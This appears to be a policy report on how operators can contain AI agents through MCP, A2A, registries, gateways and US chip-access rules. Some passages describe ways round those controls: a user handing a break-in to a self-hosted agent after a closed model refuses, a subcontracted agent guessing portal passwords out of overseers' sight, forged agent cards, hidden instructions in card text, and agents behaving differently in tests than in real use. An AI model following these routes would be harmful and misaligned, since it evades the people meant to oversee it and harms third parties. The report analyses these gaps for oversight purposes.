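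## What MCP lets an agent reach

An OpenClaw owner who replaces Claude with Kimi can keep the agent's tools because the tools do not depend on either model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes this independence common. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot have since adopted it. If any model can use the same calendar or shop, a user loses less when one operator refuses to serve them.

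### Hosts, clients and servers

An MCP connection involves a host, a client and a server. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as Claude Desktop or a self-hosted harness. It creates a separate client to communicate with each server. The server is a program that gives the agent access to something, such as a calendar, a database or a shop's ordering system.

A local server runs on the user's own machine, where no outside company can watch or block its exchanges with the host. A remote server runs on the internet, and any MCP client can try to connect to it.

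According to the Model Context Protocol project's architecture guide, the full conversation stays with the host, and each server receives only the information it needs. A shop would see an order for 40 prepaid phones but not the conversation where the user explained what they were for. This protects honest customers' privacy but leaves the shop with little evidence of a bad purpose.

### A purchase, message by message

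Suppose a shop runs a remote server and a user asks an agent to buy printer paper.

1. The client asks the server for its tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it accepts.
2. The host passes the list to the model, which chooses a tool called `create_basket`. The client sends the call, and the server returns a basket number.
3. The model chooses `add_item`. This time the client sends two arguments, the basket number and the product code for the paper.
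4. The server adds the paper and returns the result. If the code is wrong, it returns an error that the model can read and correct.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the section of the specification on these messages, uses a similar basket as an example. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. The host has to provide that option, and the shop cannot check whether it did.

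Before the revision of 28 July 2026, the client and server began by agreeing on a version and a set of features, and the server issued a session number for the client to repeat in later requests. According to the release-candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the revision drops both the opening exchange and the session. Each request now carries its own version and features, and a client can ask the server to describe itself first but does not have to.

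Listing and calling tools work much as before. The server now tells the client how long it may reuse a list of tools. If the server needs something from the user during a call, such as confirmation of a price, it returns a question and the client repeats the call with the answer. A self-hosted agent could supply that answer itself, so a shop that wants a person's consent would do better to ask the person on its own website.

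The older version of the protocol will remain in use for some time. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide to one of the official software development kits, explains that developers must opt in to the new one.

### Who grants and withdraws access

MCP makes authorisation optional. Remote servers that follow its recommended method use OAuth, a common standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing the password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps. The server rejects the first request and directs the client to an authorisation server. The client opens a login page in the user's browser, where the user signs in and approves access. The authorisation server then issues an access token, a string of characters that the client attaches to every later request.

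The shop may run the authorisation server itself or rely on another company's. A token is valid only at the MCP server it was issued for, and its scopes limit what the agent may do there. If an agent with permission only to read files tries to change one, the server rejects the request. The agent can then ask the user to approve a wider scope.

The authorisation server can end access by letting the token expire and declining to renew it. Services that use OAuth usually also let users disconnect an application in their account settings, and the shop can close the account. A host can delete its copy of the token, but this doesn't cancel any other copy.

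A company that only supplies the model has no part in issuing or cancelling the token, but it could still refuse to generate the next tool call. A company that also runs the assistant has more control, because its own systems present the token to the shop.

### What a server can tell about the model

MCP does not require any particular model. Every request must state the protocol version and the client's features, but none of the standard fields names the model. The client's name is optional, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns developers not to rely on it for security because nobody verifies it. A server therefore usually can't tell whether a closed model or a self-hosted one chose the tool call.

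A request's network address can help show where an agent is hosted. When a user adds a remote server to Claude's apps, the requests come from Anthropic's cloud, not the user's device. A shop could admit only requests from Anthropic's addresses. That would block self-hosted agents, but it would also block every other company's assistant until the shop added that company's addresses.

A server can also require applications to identify themselves. Under the method that MCP now prefers, an application does this with a web address, and the authorisation server can accept only trusted domains. This works less well for programs on a user's own machine, because the method cannot by itself stop one local program from impersonating another, according to a Model Context Protocol design proposal. An older method, which MCP is phasing out, lets programs register themselves. This can leave an administrator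 with hundreds or thousands of records for one application, according to a Model Context Protocol post on client registration.

Even if a shop correctly identifies the application an agent is using, it does not know which model the application is running. Some developers already run Claude Code with other companies' models, so a shop that admits Claude Code cannot assume it is dealing with Claude.

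Servers could require stronger proof, because MCP lets them agree on their own authentication methods with clients. A group of operators could issue a signed credential for each approved agent, much as *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes for its agent market. The credential would keep unapproved agents out of only those servers that required it.

### The same shop through two agents

Suppose the user buys the paper through Claude, and Anthropic later suspends the user's account for something unrelated to the shop. The user then installs goose, an open-source harness that supports MCP, and connects it to a downloaded model on a rented computer. The user gives goose the address of the shop's server, signs in to the same shop account and approves access again. The shop issues a new token and offers the same tools.

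The new agent might be able to finish an order that Claude started. A basket can outlast the connection that created it, so the user could copy the basket's number from the old conversation. This would work if the shop ties the basket to the customer's account and not to the application.

| Party | Through the hosted assistant | Through the self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Model operator** | Sees the conversation, tool calls and results. Can refuse a request or suspend the user. | There is no model operator to see or block anything. |
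| **Shop's server** | Sees the shop account, each call and Anthropic's network address. Can refuse the call, the token, the account or all traffic from Anthropic. | Sees the shop account, each call and the rented computer's address. Can refuse the call, the token, the account or that address. |
| **User** | Sees what the assistant displays. Can refuse calls when the assistant asks, or disconnect the shop. | Can inspect every message and change any rule on the machine. Can disconnect the shop. |

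If goose used a hosted model, the model's operator would see the calls and results and could refuse to continue. The company that rents out the computer could also shut it down.

The example assumes that the shop requires a login. Without one, a server has trouble telling apart the users of a hosted assistant such as Claude, because Anthropic does not forward their network addresses or user IDs. To block one abusive user, the shop might have to block everyone who connects through Anthropic. A self-hosted agent reveals its own machine's address, but its owner can easily rent another machine.

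Anthropic's suspension costs this user some time and perhaps a better model. If the shop closes the account instead, neither agent can use it.

### Replacing an agent without moving it

MCP carries requests and results. It does not transfer model weights or a running agent, although people sometimes describe it as a way to move agents between platforms. An agent's memory and instructions also move separately, as ordinary files in OpenClaw's case.

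MCP reduces the work needed to replace the model or harness. Without a common standard, developers would have to write a separate connector for every combination of harness and service. In a hypothetical case with 20 harnesses and 500 services, they would need 10,000 connectors. With MCP, each harness and each service needs to support the standard only once, for a total of 520 implementations. MCP saves the most work for a new harness that no service would otherwise have supported.

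At the launch of the foundation that now manages MCP, Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare said that open standards let anyone build agents "without the fear of vendor lock-in" (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Lock-in also helps make an operator's ban effective, so MCP probably raises *r*, the share of blocked activity that continues elsewhere, though nobody has measured by how much.

MCP may matter less to *r* as models improve. Many services already offer ordinary APIs, and a capable coding agent can write its own connectors to them. Withdrawing MCP would then delay a skilled user only briefly, though it would have a greater effect on someone who depends on ready-made connections.

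### The Agentic AI Foundation

In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund. Its board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of technical decisions, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement.

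The Model Context Protocol's governance rules give maintainers' seats to individuals and reserve none for companies. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision. Large developers still have influence through their employees, including OpenAI's Nick Cooper, a core maintainer.

The foundation and the maintainers have some power over the standard. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that it holds the trademarks, so it could object if a product misused the MCP name. The maintainers write the specification and use a set of tests to grade the official software development kits. They can also remove entries from the official list of servers.

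None of this lets them stop an agent. The licence for the Model Context Protocol specification lets anyone use and modify it, and messages travel between client and server without passing through the foundation. The specification's strongest instructions, which use the word "MUST", bind only developers who want their software to comply. The November 2025 version states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

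The transfer therefore did little to weaken operator-based containment. Anthropic had already published MCP as an open standard and could not have stopped strangers from using it. The company did give up the ability to change the official standard on its own, for example to require every agent to name its model. The maintainers could still add such a rule, but a self-hosted agent could give a false model name.

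The foundation may be more useful as a place for companies to agree on rules. Its first members included companies whose services agents might use, such as Shopify, Salesforce and the payments company Adyen. If they adopted common conditions for admitting agents, each could enforce them on its own servers.

### How many public servers require authorisation

Two measurements from 2026 show how unevenly public servers control access. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used security search engines to find 28,715 possible servers, sent each an MCP greeting, and confirmed 7,973 as live.

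| Access control | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

About three-fifths of the servers therefore required some credential. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, where anyone could search more than 5,000 records that included names, phone numbers and physical addresses.

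In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources, including code-sharing sites and lists of MCP servers. Over four rounds in July 2026, the study confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them. Of the tested servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, but some of these may have been protected by fixed keys. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%. The two studies drew on different sources, and servers that let a tester in may be easier to include in a test like Padilla's.

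Neither sample covers all of MCP. Padilla cites a count of more than 21,000 public endpoints in May 2026, and neither study could include local servers or those on private company networks. Both also give an abandoned demonstration server the same weight as a busy payment service. The share of important transactions that require a login could be much higher than either study suggests.

A login can also have security flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Some servers accepted application identities that nobody had registered, which undermines any attempt to admit only trusted applications. The result may not hold for all OAuth servers, because the tests worked only on servers that let applications register themselves. The researchers also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may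 be better protected.

Even a perfect login would only partly help with containment. The shop could use it to identify the customer who approved the access, but a self-hosted agent could log in as easily as a hosted one if the customer approved both. The share of servers with authorisation therefore measures how many can exclude a particular account, and it overstates how many can exclude agents without an operator.

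### Registries, gateways and permissions

A registry is a list that helps people and agents find servers. The official MCP Registry checks that publishers control the names they use, but leaves scanning code for security flaws to others. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* calls the registry "quite permissive". The registry's maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work, but keep servers with known security flaws. Removing a server from the registry does not shut it down, and its description usually stays available, marked as deleted.

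Other organisations can run stricter lists. Under the Model Context Protocol registry guide, they can add user ratings and security scan results. A hospital could, for example, let its agents connect only to a list of servers that its own staff had checked. It would need to keep the list current, because 41.6% of the servers that Padilla found in one round had disappeared about three days later.

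Registries offer little control over a determined user, who can type in a server's address without consulting any list. They also screen servers, not the agents that connect to them, so they are better at protecting an honest agent from a malicious server than at protecting a shop from a malicious agent.

A gateway sits between agents and servers and inspects each request, so it can block traffic as well as list it. The July 2026 revision makes this easier for remote servers, because requests now name the operation and the tool in a header, a label outside the main message. A gateway can therefore allow `search` and refuse `add_item` without opening the message. Servers that follow the specification reject a request whose header does not match its contents, so an agent cannot disguise a purchase as a search.

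A company can set its network to block MCP traffic that bypasses the gateway. The gateway then covers employees' self-hosted agents as well as hosted ones, whichever model they use. A user at home can connect to the server directly. If the shop puts a gateway in front of its own server, that gateway covers the home user too, because every MCP request to the shop has to pass through it.

The server's own permissions are the most precise of these controls. A server can show different tools to different callers, and the specification requires it to limit how often callers use them. A shop might let any signed-in agent search but allow purchases only above a certain level of proof, or cap what each account can spend in a day. These limits apply equally to Claude and to a downloaded model. If enough important services adopted them, they could also slow the chain reactions that worry Tomašev and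 colleagues.

Permissions control what an agent does but reveal little about its purpose. An agent with access to customer records can use the same tool to answer a complaint or to choose fraud victims. Someone with many accounts can stay below the limit on each. If a shop restricts its MCP server, an agent may still be able to make the same purchase through the shop's website.

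## How A2A passes work between operators

MCP lets an agent use a tool, such as a shop's ordering system. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets an agent give a whole task to another agent, which may belong to another company and run on a model that the first company knows nothing about. Work can therefore leave an operator's control without anyone breaking that operator's rules.

Google announced A2A in April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hiring manager whose agent asks other agents to find candidates for a job and later to check their backgrounds. Google donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation that June. In August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosted MCP, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). As with MCP, the foundation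 maintains the standard but does not handle the tasks that agents send one another.

### From agent card to finished work

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls the agent that requests work the client and the agent that receives it the remote agent. The client first reads the remote agent's card, a small file that the agent's owner usually publishes at a fixed address on a website. The card lists the agent's skills, where to send work and how to log in. The remote agent can offer a more detailed card to clients that have logged in.

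The client then sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. The remote agent can answer a simple request straight away. For longer work it creates a task with its own ID, which the client can use to check progress for hours or days. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, lists the states that a task can be in. Leaving out one that serves only as a technical default, they are:

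| Stage | Possible states |
|---|---|
| Active | Submitted, working |
| Paused | Input required, authorisation required |
| Finished | Completed, failed, cancelled, rejected |

The remote agent returns its output as an artifact, such as a report or an image. The client can ask it to cancel a task, but the specification does not guarantee success, because the work may already be finished or the remote agent may not support cancellation at that stage.

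The client does not need to know how the remote agent did the work. The specification calls this "opaque execution" and lists it among the protocol's guiding principles. Agents work together using the abilities they declare and the information they exchange, and they can keep their plans, memory and tools private. This lets companies connect agents that different suppliers built in different ways. A company can also protect its trade secrets and change its model without requiring any changes from its customers.

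An agent's owner also need not disclose which model it runs. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists a card's required and optional fields, and none is for the model. An owner could name the model in the card's description, but the client would have to trust that the owner was telling the truth.

### A task that passes through three agents

Suppose a furniture retailer's purchasing agent runs on a closed model. The model's operator forbids hacking, and the retailer requires an employee to approve each request the agent sends to another company.

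1. The retailer's agent reads a sourcing company's card, logs in and asks for the best prices on 2,000 oak tables. An employee approves the request.
2. The sourcing company's agent accepts the task and chooses 60 factories. It then creates a second task, collecting the factories' prices, for a freelancer's agent. That agent runs GLM-5.3 on the freelancer's own computer.
3. Many of the factories do not publish their prices. The freelancer's agent guesses passwords for their customer portals and copies the confidential price lists.
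4. The freelancer's agent returns a table of prices. The sourcing company's agent adds shipping costs and sends the retailer a comparison.

| Agent | Who can keep records, and of what | Whose rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's | The retailer and its model's operator can log the prompts, the approved request and the finished comparison. | The operator's usage policy and the retailer's approval rule |
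| Sourcing company's | The company can log the retailer's request, its own agent's work, the second task and the table of prices. If it uses a hosted model, that model's operator can log the prompts and replies. | The company's own policies, its contract with the retailer and the terms of any model operator it uses |
| Freelancer's | Only the freelancer can log the agent's reasoning. The factories' portals may record the logins. | Whatever the freelancer agreed with the sourcing company, with no operator to enforce it |

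The law against hacking applies at every step, but nobody who could stop the freelancer's agent is watching it. The retailer's operator has followed all its own rules, and saw an ordinary request for prices and an ordinary table in reply. The employee who approved the request had no reason to suspect that a freelancer would be involved, because A2A does not require the sourcing company to mention one.

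If a factory later complains, an investigator would have to work backwards through three sets of records. Ghumare notes that when one request crosses several systems, each system logs its part separately. Reid and colleagues call the result a broken attribution chain. They suggest that companies share a way of identifying agents and a log that nobody can secretly alter, and that each company sign the record of what its own agents did. A signature would stop the company from changing its account later, but would not prove that the account is true. The freelancer would also have to take part, and one whose agent breaks into portals has strong reasons to refuse.

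Some of this information gets lost even inside one company. Eon, a cloud data company, used A2A to connect specialist agents within its own assistant. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough detail about an answer's sources for someone else to check it. Companies can add this information through A2A extensions if both sides agree to use them. When Google donated the protocol in 2025, it listed agent identity and delegated authority among the subjects that still needed standards.

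Stopping the work is also harder across three agents. The retailer can cancel its task with the sourcing company, but it has no connection to the freelancer. The sourcing company would have to cancel its own task with the freelancer, whose agent could ignore the request. A2A can therefore carry a request for the chain-wide stop that *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for, but it can't enforce one.

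The retailer has more control over anything that requires its own accounts. If the freelancer's agent needed the retailer's login for a supplier's website, it could pause its task and ask for authorisation. The sourcing company's agent could then pause too and pass the request up to the retailer, giving the retailer and its operator a chance to ask questions or refuse. Ghumare advises sending the login details through a separate channel, because every agent in the chain could read them if they were sent through A2A. The chance to refuse does not help in the example, because the agent there guesses passwords instead of asking for them.

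Human subcontractors cause the same problem, and businesses have learned to cope with it. The retailer's contract could forbid subcontracting, or make the sourcing company pay for any harm its subcontractors do. Such terms work reasonably well when the sourcing company has a reputation and money to lose, but less well when an agent can find and hire a dozen anonymous subcontractors in an afternoon and neither company's staff has time to check them.

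A user could also arrange such a chain deliberately. If a closed model refuses to break into a portal, the user can have it plan the project and analyse the results, and assign the break-in to a self-hosted agent. This weakens the claim that operators need to control only the most capable agents, because a very capable agent can follow the rules while a weaker one does the forbidden work. The weaker agent must still be able to carry out the break-in, but GLM-5.3 probably can in many cases.

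### What a signed agent card proves

A client that relies on a forged card could send its work to the wrong agent. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address where clients send work. In another attack, the card's descriptions contain hidden instructions for the client's model. According to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, an attacker could also remove a login requirement or advertise skills that the real agent lacks.

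Version 1.0 of A2A, which its maintainers froze in March 2026, specifies how to sign a card. The owner puts the card into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or order do not matter, and signs the result with a private key. The client puts the card into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed a skill or address since the card was signed, the check fails. AG2's software makes both signing and checking optional, so a client is protected only if the owner signs the card and the client checks the signature.

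A valid signature proves that whoever holds a particular key signed these exact contents. It shows who published the card only if the client already knows whose key it is. An impostor can make a new key, sign a false card with it and pass the mathematical check. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes signed cards as a form of "cryptographic identity verification", which slightly overstates what a signature proves. Ghumare more carefully says that after checking a signature, the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

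Even when the client knows the publisher, the signature does not show which model the agent runs. The sourcing company could replace a closed model with a downloaded one, and its card would remain valid because nothing on it had changed. Even if the card named a model, the signature would prove only that the company had made that claim.

A signature also doesn't show how the agent behaves. The retailer could test the sourcing company's agent before hiring it, but Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may perform well in a test and behave differently in real use, where its owner has other incentives. A test can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that an agent lacks one. In the furniture example, the sourcing company and the freelancer could both have had valid signed cards, but the retailer would have checked only the sourcing company's because it never dealt with the freelancer directly.

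Signatures still make it harder to impersonate an honest company, and they connect a card to someone a customer can sue or a regulator can question. An operator that wants to limit its agents to known partners needs signatures as a first step.

### When only some agents accept shared rules

Reid and colleagues classify groups of agents by the rules all their members share. In the simplest case, one organisation governs every agent. Under what they call federated governance, several organisations agree on common rules and systems, much as airlines and national regulators follow international rules when a flight crosses a border. In an open environment, no authority governs every agent. The retailer and the sourcing company might have had a federated arrangement, but hiring the freelancer connected it to the open environment.

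Some agents in an open environment can still follow common rules voluntarily. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance, because it relies on several independent authorities. Each participating agent needs to connect to shared services that it trusts, find other agents that follow the same standards and verify that they do. The services might include a register of identities and a record of each agent's past conduct. Agents that have not joined still operate on the same network, and participants may encounter them.

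The technical standards for digital credentials already exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues them to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this with Let's Encrypt, whose certificates for secure website connections became almost universal because they were free and automatic. Nobody has the funding or the standing to do the same for agents. Cancelling a credential is also hard, because no central service knows everyone who might rely on it. Short-lived credentials reduce this problem but do not suit agents that run for months.

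Self-hosted agents have the most trouble joining. A commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but it has no incentive to vouch for an agent on a stranger's computer. If platforms become the main issuers, membership may depend on who hosts an agent rather than how safely it behaves. A careful hobbyist's agent would then look the same as a criminal's. An independent issuer that verified owners could admit both hosted and self-hosted agents, including those that run on open-weight models. The issuer would know whom to hold responsible, but it couldn't see what the agents were doing as an operator can.

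Reid and colleagues suggest that companies that deal with unknown agents anyway should assume any of them may be hostile. A company can give its own agent few tools and a narrow job, or limit which outsiders it deals with and how much is at stake. These measures protect the company and its customers, but they do not restrain how those outsiders deal with anyone else.

### Admitting only registered agents

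*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a stricter answer, a network that admits only registered agents, each with a verified owner. Registration protects members. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million of them, which security researchers could trace to only about 17,000 people. On such a site, one person can create hundreds of agents that praise one another and make a fraud look trustworthy. If every agent has a verified owner, a reputation system can count praise from the same person's agents as one opinion. The network can also expel an owner, who can't simply return under a new name.

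The protection weakens when outsiders, who avoid the cost of safety checks, offer useful work at a lower price. Let *s* be the amount a member saves by hiring an unregistered agent, and *l* the loss the member expects from bad work or fraud. If the network forbids such hiring, let *q* be the chance that it catches the member and *F* the penalty. The member has a financial reason to stay inside only if:

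*s* < *l* + *qF*

Suppose a registered agent charges $100 for a job and an unregistered one charges $40, so *s* is $60. If the member expects to lose an average of $15 through bad work, hiring the unregistered agent still saves $45. A network that catches one in ten cases would need a penalty of more than $450 to outweigh that saving, and one that catches one in a hundred would need more than $4,500. These figures are invented, but they show why A2A's opacity matters. If a member can hire outsiders without its customers noticing, *q* is small and the penalty has to be very large.

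The formula leaves out harm to other people. The sourcing company gets accurate prices from the freelancer, while the factories are harmed by the break-ins. A member that cares only about its own losses may therefore choose an outsider precisely when the outsider's methods help its business at everyone else's expense. Reid and colleagues describe a similar pressure on agents that share a limited resource, where those that hold back lose out to those that do not, and recommend that a common authority enforce the limits.

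Expulsion could be a large enough penalty if membership is very valuable. A bank that would lose access to its customers has good reason to check its subcontractors, but a small sourcing company with plenty of other business may not. The network could also hold members responsible for everything they delegate, however many agents the work passes through. This would encourage honest companies to ask more questions, but enforcement would still depend on someone discovering the harm and tracing it back.

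Payment is another possible point of control, because A2A does not move money. The Linux Foundation announced in April 2026 that more than 60 organisations support a companion standard for agent payments. If the main payment services refused to pay unregistered agents, the freelancer could still use cryptocurrency or an ordinary bank transfer that did not mention an agent, though that would be inconvenient.

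Members may also leave the network by accident. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an OpenClaw agent accept messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram. A registered agent compromised in the same way would still have valid credentials while it followed an outsider's instructions. Its owner could reduce this risk by allowing it to connect only to approved services, but this would make it less useful.

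### How much work crosses company lines

All this matters less if companies rarely use A2A with one another. The Linux Foundation reported in April 2026 that more than 150 organisations supported the standard, up from about 50 a year earlier. Microsoft and Amazon had built it into their platforms for business agents, and companies were using it in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) also lists mobile platforms. But a company can support a standard without using it much, and neither announcement gives the number of tasks that pass between companies.

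Other evidence suggests the number is small. Rijo (2026) reports in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that only five of 22 AI companies used the protocol in November. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen organisations use such protocols even between their own departments, though they thank only ten people for advice on industry practice and could easily have missed organisations that did. Most of their examples of business negotiations also have an agent on only one side. For example, Pactum's agents negotiate with people at Walmart's suppliers.

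Public agent cards are rare too. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, documentation for a tool that checks websites, says there is no verifiably identified publisher of one on the open web. That slightly overstates the case, since specification.website publishes a card, though only as a worked example. Lumar also reports that agents already look for cards at the standard address. A search of the open web would miss companies that exchange cards privately, so it is weak evidence about trade between established partners.

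Operators may still see some of that trade. Google Cloud lets other companies sell A2A agents through its AI Agent Marketplace, where Google can presumably decide which ones to list. A customer who hires an agent there is much easier to supervise than one who finds a freelancer's card on the open web. A2A has no standard registry, so marketplaces like this may become the usual way to find an agent. Their owners would then have considerable influence over which agents get work, but not over what those agents delegate afterwards.

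A2A is little used, so it is a small threat to containment at the end of 2026, though its place in the main business platforms could let its use grow quickly. Agents can also delegate work without A2A, by hiring other agents through email, an ordinary API or a messaging app. In the AI Village, a long-running experiment by the organisation Sage, agents whose task was to contact outsiders set up their own public contact page on GitHub and added themselves to registers of agents.

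## The US rule on remote chip access and the role of compute suppliers

The freelancer in the furniture example ran GLM-5.3 on their own computer, which very few people could do. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control where it runs, but the largest models need specialised chips with a great deal of memory. Most people who want to use such chips have to rent them from a compute supplier, who could refuse. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

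### How much memory a model needs

A computer has to keep a model's parameters in memory while the model runs. The minimum is simple to work out:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often store each parameter in two bytes. They can round it to fit into one byte or half a byte, usually with some loss of accuracy. A billion parameters at one byte each take up one gigabyte (GB).

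NVIDIA's model page, *GLM-5.2*, lists 753 billion parameters. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* gives the exact count in the published files as 753,329,940,480, slightly more than the 744 billion that Z.ai advertises for this family. GLM-5.3 has the same base model, so it needs the same memory. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters for Moonshot's model. Qwen3-30B, which Fenoglio and colleagues ran locally, has about 30 billion.

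| Model | Two bytes each | One byte each | Half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

The real requirements are higher because the computer also needs memory for the text the model is working on. vLLM is a free program for running models on servers, and its guide *GLM-5.2* (2026) sets a minimum of 893 GB for the one-byte version. NVIDIA's half-byte version takes up 465 GB instead of 377 GB because NVIDIA compressed only parts of the model. vLLM recommends at least 558 GB for that version.

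GLM-5.2 uses only about 39 billion of its parameters for each token. This makes it faster but does not reduce the memory it needs, because it uses different parameters for different tokens.

A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB of memory, too little for the one-byte version of GLM-5.2 but enough for a half-byte one. Eight of NVIDIA's H200 chips, with 141 GB each, can hold the one-byte version. NVIDIA's compressed version runs only on its newer Blackwell chips, but someone else has published a similar version, Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 W4AFP8*, for the previous generation, which includes 80 GB chips.

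Kimi K3 is harder to host. Moonshot already stores most of its parameters in half a byte each, and the download is still about 1,560 GB, according to the cloud company Lambda. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends two servers with eight H200s each. A user's post on Hugging Face puts the practical minimum at eight of NVIDIA's B300s, which have 288 GB each. Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, but that advice is for companies with many customers, and one person with a few agents could manage with far fewer.

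Renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour on 24 November, according to an index cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). At that price, eight B300s would cost about $58 an hour, or $1,380 a day. Four would have enough memory for the one-byte version of GLM-5.2 and would cost about $29 an hour. These prices are high for a hobbyist who wants to run an assistant all day, but a fraudster who needs a capable model for an afternoon could easily afford them.

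### What fits on a home computer

At half a byte per parameter, Qwen3-30B fits on the gaming computer with 24 GB of graphics memory that the Forrester analyst considered. GLM-5.2 would fit on one of the 256 GB Apple desktops only if someone compressed it to about a quarter of a byte per parameter, or 188 GB. Compression that heavy tends to make a model less reliable, which matters a great deal for an agent that has to complete dozens of steps.

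In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. Large open-weight models are four to seven months behind. If a one-year lag still holds, a home computer will be able to run a model about as good as the best closed models of late 2025 by the end of 2026, and one at the level of Claude Mythos Preview around April 2027.

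That date is a rough guess. Epoch's estimate is more than a year old, and the leading open models have since grown far beyond what a graphics card can hold. Small models may also do better on short tests than in long agent tasks, where the growing record of earlier steps takes up memory that the weights also need. For now, someone who wants to run a near-frontier agent without a model operator will usually need a compute supplier.

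### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over the internet did not fall under its export rules. A Chinese company that could not import an NVIDIA chip could therefore rent access to one in Malaysia.

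The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes much of this gap. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

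According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s, or 95 servers with eight each. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

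A data centre also needs a licence if it crosses the threshold after its chips have arrived. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS judges applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

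Chip exporters and data centres must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether anyone in the listed countries indirectly owns or controls them. These checks are mainly about who the customer is. A supplier would need to know what the customer's software does if the customer claimed the exemption for recommender systems, but otherwise whether the rule applies depends on ownership and the amount of computing power.

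The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026) considers the threshold low, writing in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that it covers almost any AI data centre. That is fair for businesses supplying Chinese AI companies, but the threshold is very high for a person running agents, because one server can run GLM-5.2 and uses about 1% of the allowance.

| Situation | Does the remote-access rule require a licence? |
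|---|---|
| An Indonesian data centre supplies Moonshot with 5,000 H200s | Yes |
| A German data centre rents one eight-chip server to a Chinese company and has no other Chinese customers | No, because it is far below the threshold |
| A Canadian company rents two servers in Canada to run Kimi K3 | No, because the customer is Canadian, even though the model is Chinese |
| Someone runs Qwen3-30B at home | No |

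### Slower releases and permanent downloads

The rule immediately affected at least one developer. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that, in the week the US announced the rule, Moonshot abandoned a plan to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Moonshot was already short of computing power. Shen's (2026) *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* reports that the company had stopped accepting new Kimi K3 subscribers in July because it could not meet demand.

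Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

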